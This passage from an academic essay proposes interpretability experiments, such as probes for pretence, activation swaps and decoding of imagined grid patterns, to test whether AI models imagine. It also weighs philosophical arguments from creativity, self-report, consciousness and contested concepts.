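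Each proposition appears in five frames, after a short description of a room that doesn't settle whether the proposition is true. The model then answers one question about what follows from the proposition and another about the actual room. The table shows the right answers when the lamp is the only source of light.

| Frame | Example | In the situation under discussion, is there light to read by? | Is the lamp actually on? |
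|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The lamp is on. | Yes | Yes |
| Supposed | Suppose that the lamp is on. | Yes | Can't tell |
| Pretended | Let's pretend that the lamp is on. | Yes | Can't tell |
| Denied | It isn't true that the lamp is on. | No | No |
| Quoted | The exercise book contains the words "the lamp is on". | Can't tell | Can't tell |

The experiment needs a denial condition because a marker that distinguished pretending from asserting, but from nothing else, might only be a marker of falsehood. It also needs a quotation condition because a model can represent a sentence without drawing any conclusions from it.

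An action would be a better measure of commitment than the last question. Suppose the model controls the light switch and the user asks it to make sure the lamp is on. If the model treats the lamp as actually on, it should leave the switch alone, but if it is only pretending, it should check. Economists often measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, but, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They also note that testing models has an advantage, because each new conversation starts from the same state. A researcher can give one model all five versions without its answer to one affecting the next, which would be impossible with a child at a tea party.

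### Two probes and a swap

The *content probe* tests whether the model represents the lamp's state in the same way in every frame. For each pair, the researcher trains a linear probe on asserted passages about 30 rooms and tests it on passages about ten other rooms, in all five frames. If Nichols and Stich's single code hypothesis holds, the probe should transfer to pretended passages.

If it doesn't, the researcher should train a new probe on pretended passages before concluding that the content is missing. Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment had rotated a model's truth direction to a cosine of about 0.58 with the original, so they trained a separate truth probe for each model. Pretence could likewise rotate the direction for "on" without removing the information.

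The *frame probe* classifies passages by frame, whatever the proposition. The researcher trains it on 150 propositions, tests it on the other 50, and repeats this with different splits until every proposition has been tested once. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The frame probe could succeed just by detecting the word "pretend", so it also needs prompts in which no word is tied to a particular frame. A note at the top could say that the red folder contains reports about the room, the blue folder contains moves in a game of pretend, and so on for the other frames. The passage then says "Blue folder: the lamp is on." Other prompts swap the colours' roles. The prompts contain the same words, so a probe that only detects vocabulary should do no better than guessing.

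Brain researchers have had a similar problem. Johnson and Johnson (2014), in *Decoding individual natural scene representations during perception and imagery*, asked people in a scanner to picture memorized scenes and cued each scene with a printed word, such as "Desert". Because a classifier might have detected the look of the words rather than the imagined scenes, they repeated the experiment with spoken words.

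The last step is to swap the frames. The average activations for the five frames differ from one another in at most four dimensions. If P picks out the part of a list of activations that lies in those dimensions, the researcher can turn a pretence into an assertion with

h_new = h_pretended + P(h_asserted − h_pretended)

Here h_asserted comes from the prompt in which the blue folder contains reports, so the two prompts line up word for word. Suppose there are three activations and only the third depends on the frame. If h_pretended is (3, 5, −2) and h_asserted is (3.1, 4.8, 2), the swap changes only the third number of h_pretended, giving (3, 5, 2). The researcher has to make the swap at every token from the note onwards, because otherwise the model could use attention to look up what the blue folder contains.

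If the frame works as an attitude, the model should still infer that there is light to read by, but it should now leave the switch alone. Replacing a quotation with a supposition should instead make the model start drawing conclusions from a sentence it had only copied.

### An illustrative result

The table gives invented results for 200 pretended propositions, one trial each, with 95% confidence intervals.

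| | Draws the right conclusion | Treats the proposition as actually true |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 184, or 92% (87–95%) | 14, or 7% (4–11%) |
| Frame swapped to asserted | 180, or 90% (85–93%) | 148, or 74% (68–80%) |
| Random change of the same size | 182, or 91% (86–94%) | 18, or 9% (6–14%) |

The swap has a large effect on commitment and little on inference. But overlapping intervals don't show that the swap left inference intact. Because the same propositions appear in every row, a better method is to count how many changed. Suppose that b = 9 propositions went from a right conclusion to a wrong one and c = 5 went the other way. With n = 200, the change in accuracy is

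(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This comes to −2 percentage points, give or take 3.7, so the true change probably lies between a loss of 5.7 points and a gain of 1.7. If the researcher had decided beforehand that a loss of less than 10 points would count as keeping the inferences, the result would pass. (The two propositions in a pair resemble each other, so a real analysis should resample whole pairs, which might widen the intervals a little.)

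The view that pretending is a distinct attitude and Langland-Hassan's reduction both predict this pattern. If the model believes that the lamp is on in the game, the swap may have removed "in the game" from the belief. A sixth frame, "According to the manual, the lamp is on," could help to separate the two views. Accepting this sentence takes only an ordinary belief about a source's content, without any pretence. The researcher trains a probe to tell pretended passages from asserted ones and then applies it to passages about the manual. On the reductive view, the results for these passages should be much like those for pretence. If pretending is a distinct attitude, they should be like those for assertions, or at least clearly different from those for the game.

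### Decoding what people imagine

The second experiment copies a method from brain imaging. Researchers train a classifier on brain activity from people looking at things, then test it on activity from people imagining them. If the classifier still works, seeing and imagining must share some patterns of activity.

The classifier in *Mental imagery can generate and regulate acquired differential fear conditioned reactivity* had to tell two visual patterns apart, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When people looked at the patterns, the classifier was right 67.4% of the time in visual area V2, 66.7% in V3 and 61.8% in a region combining V4 and V3AB. When they imagined the patterns, the figures were 56.6%, 60.1% and 59.4%. All six results were significantly above chance, though the imagined ones not by much. Recordings from single cells give clearer evidence. Caltech's *Imagine That*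 (2026) describes a study of epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. When the patients imagined objects they had seen, roughly 40% of the recorded cells became active again and responded similarly.

Successful classification does not show that the imagined pattern has the right shape. A classifier might succeed because people attend to different places when they imagine different things, as Senden, Emmerling and colleagues (2019) explain in *Reconstructing imagined letters from early visual cortex reveals tight topographic correspondence*. Earlier reconstructions of imagined shapes had appeared in the right part of the visual field but looked nothing like the shapes. Senden and colleagues trained six people to picture the letters H, T, S and C inside a white box, using a different pattern of tones to cue each letter. They then turned activity in the early visual cortex back into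 images, using a map of which part of the visual field each spot in that cortex responds to. The resulting images kept the shapes of the letters.

Not all of the human evidence favours a pictorial account of imagery. In *Generic decoding of seen and imagined objects using hierarchical visual features*, Horikawa and Kamitani (2017) trained decoders on the brain activity of five people looking at 1,200 pictures from 150 categories. The decoders could also help identify imagined objects from 50 further categories. They worked best with features of intermediate complexity, which Horikawa and Kamitani describe as neither simply pictorial nor conceptual.

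### A shape that the prompt does not describe

The researcher could give made-up names, such as "dax", to 40 black-and-white patterns on an 8-by-8 grid, then briefly train a vision-language model to match names and patterns. The names would serve the same purpose as Senden and colleagues' tones, cueing the patterns without describing them. Simple patterns are also easier to check for than a freely imagined scene. *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery* points out that when someone imagines a tree, the branches may not have fixed positions, so researchers have nothing definite to look for.

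The decoder learns from other patterns, which the model receives as ordinary images. It predicts whether the square at each image position is black. In Gemma-3-27B, each square would cover four positions. The test prompt reads "Picture a dax in the frame below", followed by a blank white image. The instruction has to come first because attention usually draws only on earlier tokens. If the decoder recovers the pattern from the blank image's positions, the instruction has produced some of what seeing a dax would produce.

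The result has to be better than the result for a prompt that only mentions the name, such as "The word dax has three letters." The experiment with Gemma and the dog lacked this comparison.

If the researcher used familiar objects instead, the decoder might detect only the topic. A technique from *The representation of object concepts across the brain* would help rule this out. The study trained decoders on brain responses to objects' shapes and tested them on responses to the same objects' colours, and vice versa. A decoder that succeeds has presumably found the concept, since an object's shape and colour don't look alike. Decoding across shape and colour almost never worked in visual areas laid out like the retina, but it did work further forward in the brain. If a decoder trained on outlines of lemons also responds to patches of yellow at some layer of a network, that layer probably represents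 the concept of a lemon and is a poor place to look for an image of one.

### Removing one corner

Suppose a dax is a bar across the top row of the grid with a stem below it. The researcher asks the model about each of the 64 squares in turn ("Is row 1, column 2 black?"), much as Senden and colleagues had people practise by judging whether a dot fell inside the imagined letter. Then she pushes the activations for the nine squares in the top-left corner towards white and asks again.

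Three of the bar's eight squares are in that corner. If the image is pictorial, the answers for those three should change and the answers for the other five should stay black. A description such as "a bar across the top and a stem below" has no separate part for the left end of the bar, so if the model uses one, the change should affect all eight squares or none. If the model uses a list of every square's colour, only three answers would change too, so the researcher would still have to check that later operations use the layout.

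Removing part of the pattern is safer than adding to it. An extra black square might be a hallucination, like those Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues induced in Gemma, but an extra white square would match what the model already sees.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe may succeed because of what it learned during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes for parts of speech. They made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label out of 45, so that "dog" might always count as a 17. Nothing about grammar helps with such labels, and a probe can only memorize them. They defined

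selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was slightly more accurate on real parts of speech, but its score was much weaker evidence about the language model because it learned random labels almost as well.

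Testing a probe on propositions, rooms or patterns absent from its training data removes much of this problem, because memorized labels don't help with new cases. A control task is still useful for choosing the probe. The researcher can also train probes on the same passages with random labels, and prefer one that learns the real labels well and the random ones badly.

However, low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe is bad. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer, which makes the task unlike anything in natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.5% on random labels, about 20 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another test in the study indicated the opposite.

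### Oversized changes and convenient layers

A large intervention can also push activations outside their normal range. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues scaled their injections because concept directions in Gemma were about twenty times longer at layer 41 than at layer 21. Even with this scaling, injections at 40% or more of the activations' length could stop the model from answering in the required format.

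The frame swap is less disruptive because it uses values that the model produced for a nearly identical prompt. The combination may still be unusual, so the experiment should include a control swap between two pretended prompts about different propositions, which should change nothing. The opposite swap, from asserted to pretended, should make the model less committed. If every swap makes it less committed, the swaps are probably just disrupting its processing.

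Choosing a layer after looking at the results is a more ordinary mistake. With 60 layers to choose from, about three would pass the usual .05 threshold by chance. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose Gemma's layer and injection strength using 50 concepts, for which Gemma correctly reported the injected thought 38% of the time. For 100 concepts not used in that choice, it did so 33% of the time. Johnson and Johnson similarly decided in advance to use 80 points from each brain region per hemisphere, and tried other numbers, from 10 to 320, only after the main analysis.

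Which layer is best can also depend on the measure. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of the language model ELMo were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but that probes on the second layer were more selective (31.4 compared with 26.0). A laboratory should therefore name both its measure and its layer before it looks at the test data.

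### What each view predicts

The rows of this table are not all rivals, since the two kinds of imagining are independent.

| If the model has | Frames experiment | Pattern experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Pictorial imagery | No prediction | The decoder recovers the pattern square by square, and altering a corner changes only that corner |
| Description-like imagery | No prediction | The model answers questions about the pattern, but altering a corner changes a whole part or nothing |
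| A distinct imaginative attitude | A marker of pretence works for new propositions and does not respond to "according to the manual"; swapping it changes commitment but not inference | No prediction |
| Only beliefs about the game, as on Langland-Hassan's reduction | The swap has the same effect, but pretence looks much like "according to the manual" | No prediction |
| No imagining | The model draws no conclusions from what it pretends, or acts as if it were true | The instruction to picture a dax does no more than a mention of the word |

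The predictions for description-like imagery are the least certain. If seeing also uses descriptions, as Pylyshyn suggested, a decoder trained on seen patterns could transfer to imagined ones. Only the result for the altered corner would then be evidence against picture-like imagery. The row for a distinct attitude also leaves open whether supposing and pretending share a marker.

### Which failures would be informative?

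If a decoder fails to find imagined patterns in a model, that is by itself only weak evidence that the model lacks imagery, because the method sometimes fails with people. In *Decoding Images in the Mind's Eye*, a classifier trained on brain activity could tell whether people were looking at faces or places, but the researchers found no significant decoding of what people imagined. That result doesn't justify concluding that the participants imagined nothing.

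The result can also depend on whether the classifier is trained on perception or imagery. *Content Representation of Tactile Mental Imagery in Primary Somatosensory Cortex* reports that a classifier trained on real vibrations against the skin could identify imagined ones, but one trained on imagined vibrations could not identify real ones. The first classifier's accuracy was 4.2 points above chance in one area of the right hemisphere.

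To learn something from a negative result, the researcher could first show the model fainter and fainter pictures of the patterns until the decoder stops detecting them. If the decoder can detect a pattern at 5% of normal contrast but finds nothing when the model is told to picture one, any image at those positions must be weaker than the signal from a very faint picture, or encoded differently. She also needs evidence that the model is doing what she asked. Sturgeon and colleagues checked that a model prompted to play a historical figure gave that figure's name, birthplace and era every time, so ignoring the role could not explain its nearly unchanged truth readings.

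The pattern experiment's most informative failure would occur if the model answered nearly all 64 questions correctly, but the decoder found nothing and altering the corner had no effect. The model would then have the information about the pattern, but not in the form that seeing produces at those positions. The researcher would still have to check the positions where the model writes its answers before ruling out pictorial imagery elsewhere.

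In the frames experiment, the frame probe can fail even if the model distinguishes pretence from report. If the model presses the switch when the lamp is only pretended to be on and leaves it alone when the lamp is reported to be on, its activations must differ somewhere, because the prompts contain the same words and only the processing can connect each folder with its role. A linear probe that finds no difference shows only that the difference isn't linear at that layer. But if the model understands the folders and still leaves the switch alone because of a lamp that is on only in the game, it has failed to quarantine the pretence, even if a probe finds a marker for it.

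## Could the question be settled without looking inside, or have no answer?

Langland-Hassan suggests that we might be able to tell that a network imagines without examining its activations at all. He thinks we have a firmer grip on what makes a product creative than on what makes a mental episode an imagining, so he starts with the product. Set out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. All genuinely creative products result from imagination.
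2. Some products of generative networks are genuinely creative.
3. The imagination behind some of these products isn't that of the user, the engineers, or the people whose work the network learned from.

It follows that some generative networks imagine. Langland-Hassan calls the first premise the creativity-requires-imagination principle. He doesn't list the third premise, but the argument fails without it, because a player piano also produces creative music that results from the composer's imagination.

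### Are the products creative, and who deserves the credit?

Langland-Hassan counts a product as creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to whoever or whatever made it. Some of his evidence that networks make such products comes from the Torrance tests, which schools use to find creatively gifted students. The tests ask for answers such as unusual uses for an object or the consequences of a strange event. In 2023, Guzik and colleagues compared eight GPT-4 sessions with 24 undergraduates. The best session equalled or beat the best student on all three criteria (fluency, flexibility and originality). Langland-Hassan also cites AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with strategies that experts didn't recognize. A later study found that human players' moves became better and more varied after programs like AlphaGo appeared.

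Langland-Hassan thinks anyone who denies that GPT-4 is creative must say either that the Torrance tests don't measure creativity or that they measure it only in people, and he finds both options awkward. The second doesn't seem so awkward. A vocabulary test can indicate how much a child has read, but it can't indicate this for a dictionary, even though a dictionary contains all the answers. AlphaGo is the better example, because its moves were valuable by the standards of Go, regardless of what the Torrance tests measure.

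The third premise is harder to assess. Langland-Hassan points out that nobody gives a deep network a list of rules that already contains its best outputs, so the novelty doesn't come from the programmer. Kind gives people more of the credit. According to Savčić's 2024 review, *Amy Kind, Imagination and Creative Thinking*, Kind's 2022 book discusses a portrait that the art collective Obvious made with a GAN. People designed the algorithm, chose the type of artwork, assembled the training pictures and decided which output to show. Kind concludes that the GAN lacked the agency a creative process requires.

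A network's dependence on its training data raises a similar worry. Langland-Hassan replies that human artists learn from others too, as Bob Dylan did from Woody Guthrie. This is a good reply to the claim that derivative work can't be creative. But we have other reasons to think that Dylan imagined things, whereas the argument is supposed to establish whether a network does.

The meaning of "genuinely creative" is also a problem. A snowflake can be new and beautiful without anyone having imagined it. Dustin Stokes and Elliot Paul, who use this example, conclude that creativity requires an agent with intentions. Langland-Hassan answers that a product can be unintended without being an accident. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonize because of the tuning, and training tunes a network in much the same way. But natural selection also produces new and useful things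 that aren't accidents, such as the first wings, without imagining them. Langland-Hassan could limit the principle to the products of thought, but then we would have to know that the network's processing is the right kind of thought, and we can't learn that from the product.

### Marisol and the songwriters

Kind also rejects the first premise. Langland-Hassan quotes her example of Marisol, who finds a creative solution to a difficult mathematical problem by taking an unusual path through rules she has been taught. Every step seems natural and even automatic to her. She never pauses to consider what to do next, and she has no imagery. Kind sees no special reason to think that Marisol used her imagination.

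Langland-Hassan replies that neither imagery nor deliberation is necessary for imagining. Many philosophers accept attitudinal imagining without imagery. As for deliberation, artists often say they have no control over their best ideas. Paul Simon says he tries not to think about what a song should say. Neil Young stops writing when he notices himself thinking, and starts again when an idea comes out of nowhere. If Simon and Young are imagining, then imagining can be automatic, and Marisol may have been imagining too.

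But the songwriters' reports don't show that they were imagining when the ideas arose. Kind and Langkau discuss a similar case, in which someone suddenly has an idea while walking home from work, and say imagination doesn't seem to play a role in coming up with it. They cite Berys Gaut's distinction between imagination as the source of a creative idea and imagination as its vehicle, which only presents what another process has produced. Young might hear a melody in his imagination only after an unconscious process has composed it.

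Kind, in *Imagination and Creative Thinking*, also has a general reason to exclude ideas that simply arrive. She holds that imagining is something we do, subject to the will. Langland-Hassan says it isn't clear what would justify restricting the word in this way. One justification is that a tune stuck in someone's head is imagery but, on most accounts, not imagining. He could answer that Young's melody is new and the stuck tune isn't. But then the two episodes might differ only in what they produce, and we would be calling one of them imagining for that reason.

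The first premise is therefore controversial, and Kind and Langkau report that most authors who address the question reject it. They include Langland-Hassan, in his own 2020 book, among those who deny that creativity requires imagination.

Savčić reports that, for Kind, the question of whether a machine can be creative can be seen to reduce to whether it can imagine. But if Marisol can be creative without imagining, it isn't obvious why a machine couldn't do the same.

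### What the argument would leave open

If all three premises were true, we would know that some network imagines, but not whether it has mental imagery, takes a non-committal attitude to a proposition, or does something else. Langland-Hassan assumes that part of what we mean by "imagination" is the sort of process that creative work requires. On that assumption, we would learn little more from the conclusion than that such a process took place.

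Two language models could write the same excellent ghost story even if only one had a marker separating the ghost from what the model treats as true. Removing the marker would make that model warn the user about the ghost. The argument leads to the same conclusion about both models, although they differ in the respect that matters for attitudinal imagining.

The argument also can't show that a network doesn't imagine. Stokes points out in *Imagination and Creativity* that anyone can easily imagine the sun setting over the sea, and that this familiar image isn't creative. A model that pictured a dax when asked would be no more creative, but it might still have an image.

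Someone could accept the first premise but argue that because networks lack imagination, they aren't genuinely creative. Langland-Hassan thinks the most likely motive for this argument is a suspicion that networks aren't conscious. The internal tests could provide a different reason. If a model wrote excellent poems but careful experiments found neither imagery nor anything like pretence, a defender of the first premise would have to either stop calling the model creative or accept that it can imagine without either of them.

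### Can the network explain itself?

Because we learn about other people's imaginings largely by talking to them, Kind suggests that we may have to wait until machines can explain how they arrived at what they made before we can assess their creativity. Langland-Hassan objects that artists often don't know where their best ideas come from, so knowing this can't be necessary for creativity, though he accepts that an explanation may sometimes increase our confidence. His objection seems right, but Kind's suggestion is mainly about how we find out whether a machine is creative. A person may imagine something and be unable to describe the process, which leaves others with less evidence.

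GPT-4's mistake about its rhyme scheme, mentioned earlier, shows that such explanations can be unreliable. But even a correct explanation may be poor evidence of how the model wrote the poem. GPT-4 also said, correctly, that it had divided the poem into three stanzas of four lines, but it could have counted the lines of the finished poem, as any reader could. It would be better to ask about something the poem doesn't reveal, such as whether the model had considered another rhyme and dropped it.

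We would then need to check the answer against the activations. Lindsey's experiment with the forced word "bread" is a small example of how this could work, since changing Claude's earlier activations changed its later judgment about what it had meant to say. A model that could reliably report such things would largely meet Kind's condition. But researchers would have to look inside the model to check that its reports were reliable, so her condition is not really an alternative to internal tests.

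### Does imagining have to be conscious?

The songwriters report that their ideas came from what Simon calls the "underground river" of the subconscious, and his case suggests that a creative process can be partly unconscious. It doesn't settle whether a system with no experience at all could imagine, because Simon is a conscious person and was presumably conscious of the song once it came to him.

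In *Against imagination*, Nanay gives two arguments for unconscious mental imagery. First, there is a lot of evidence that perception can be unconscious, and he says it would be arbitrary to accept unconscious perceptual processing when the senses trigger it but deny it when they don't. Second, he cites evidence that at least some people with aphantasia still have perceptual representations that were not triggered by matching input.

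Both arguments depend on defining imagery by the kind of processing involved. Someone who thinks an image is essentially an experience can accept all of Nanay's evidence and still say that the people with aphantasia have the usual cause of imagery without the imagery itself. The way philosophers describe imagining gives this view some support. Kind, for example, explains imagistic imagining partly by saying that picturing a basketball feels similar to seeing one, and an image that feels like nothing can't resemble seeing in that way.

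The disagreement may be partly about words. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) argues that we can partly distinguish types of mental state without deciding whether they must be conscious, as psychologists do when they study unconscious perception. It grants that pain and episodic memory are harder cases, because people often define them as involving conscious experience. Even then, researchers can study an unconscious counterpart, such as the "episodic-like" memory of scrub jays. If imagery is also defined this way, the pattern experiment would test for imagery-like processing, using the same method.

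If imagining must be conscious, a model could pass every test in the previous section and still not imagine, so researchers would need separate evidence of experience. Negative results would still count, because a model with no imagery of any kind would have no imagistic imagining, whether or not imagining requires consciousness.

Nanay allows unconscious imagery but defines sensory imagination as the voluntary use of *conscious* imagery. He defines propositional imagination as supposing something and elaborating it with imagery, which he says need not be conscious. Oddly, these definitions imply that a network without experience could never imagine a cat in the sensory sense, but they don't rule out that it could imagine *that* there is a cat behind the suitcase.

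### Is "imagination" like "lily"?

Nanay would prefer to explain the mind without the concept of imagination. He compares it to "lily", a useful word in conversation that doesn't pick out a category biologists recognize. Biologists use the genus *Erythronium* instead. He thinks psychologists should similarly replace imagination with mental imagery, which they can define and measure. He doesn't object to the concept because imagination takes many forms, since mammals do too, and "mammal" is a good scientific category.

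The replacement has to cover attitudinal imagining as well, so Nanay argues that this kind of imagining also involves imagery. When people hear a description, early visual areas of the brain respond even if no conscious image occurs, and a verbal label can, in less than a tenth of a second, affect how people recognize a shape. He adds that supposing that a = b is complete as soon as one grasps it, whereas imagining that Paris is the capital of Italy requires filling in the situation. Further propositions can't explain the difference, because a mathematician who supposes something in order to refute it also adds them. Nanay concludes that imagery fills in the situation.

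This evidence comes from human brains, and we can't assume it applies to networks. A model trained only on text might turn "Paris is the capital of Italy" into a detailed story without any imagery. On Nanay's account, the model would only be supposing. That may be right, but it seems strange if the story is detailed and the model keeps it separate from the facts.

Imagery also can't do everything that people use the concept of imagination for. Van Leeuwen's cases of the armchair in the dark and the imaginary cat differ in whether the man takes the thing to be there, not in his image of it. Nanay could explain the cat case by adding a supposition to the image, but then his account would need more than imagery.

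If Nanay is right, the pattern experiment would still test whether a model has imagery and whether the format is pictorial. Researchers would lose only the last step, from imagery to imagination. The frames experiment would still test supposition, but researchers might have to describe its results differently, because Nanay is also suspicious of "belief" and prefers to speak of representations. They could still report that one representation of the lamp leads the model to leave the switch alone and another doesn't.

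### A concept people will keep arguing about

Stuart doubts that the question will ever have an agreed answer, for a different reason. He thinks imagination is an *essentially contested concept*, a term he takes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. Such concepts, which also include art and democracy, are complex, so people can reasonably emphasize different parts of them. We could split them into narrower concepts, but we are reluctant to, because clear examples unify them and because we use them to draw attention to important achievements.

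This challenges the whole strategy of taking each definition of imagination in turn and asking whether a network satisfies it. Stuart says even if we agreed on a complete list of definitions, we would still disagree about whether AI met any one of them, because each of us would interpret the other definitions in light of our own. He suspects values are involved. Someone who thinks imagination is what makes people special may accept that a network keeps its simulations separate from its actions, but say that real imagination also requires spontaneity. An optimist can answer that spontaneity isn't necessary, or that networks have a version of it.

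Stuart is probably right about loose terms. As we have seen, people can disagree about whether a diffusion model's processing is "perceptual" and about how much leakage is compatible with pretence. His claim is less plausible for precise predictions. When a researcher alters the corner of an imagined dax, what she values about imagination may well affect whether she calls the result imagining, but it doesn't affect how many answers change.

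Stuart (2024), in *Experimental philosophy of imagination and creativity*, argues that empirical work is necessary for the philosophy of both subjects. He thinks asking whether AI can imagine is still worthwhile because it makes people consider what they care about in imagination, and different concerns can call for different evidence. A novelist who wants a program to suggest plots may care only whether the suggestions surprise her. If the program can also change her calendar, she has reason to care whether it keeps its stories separate from her actual appointments.
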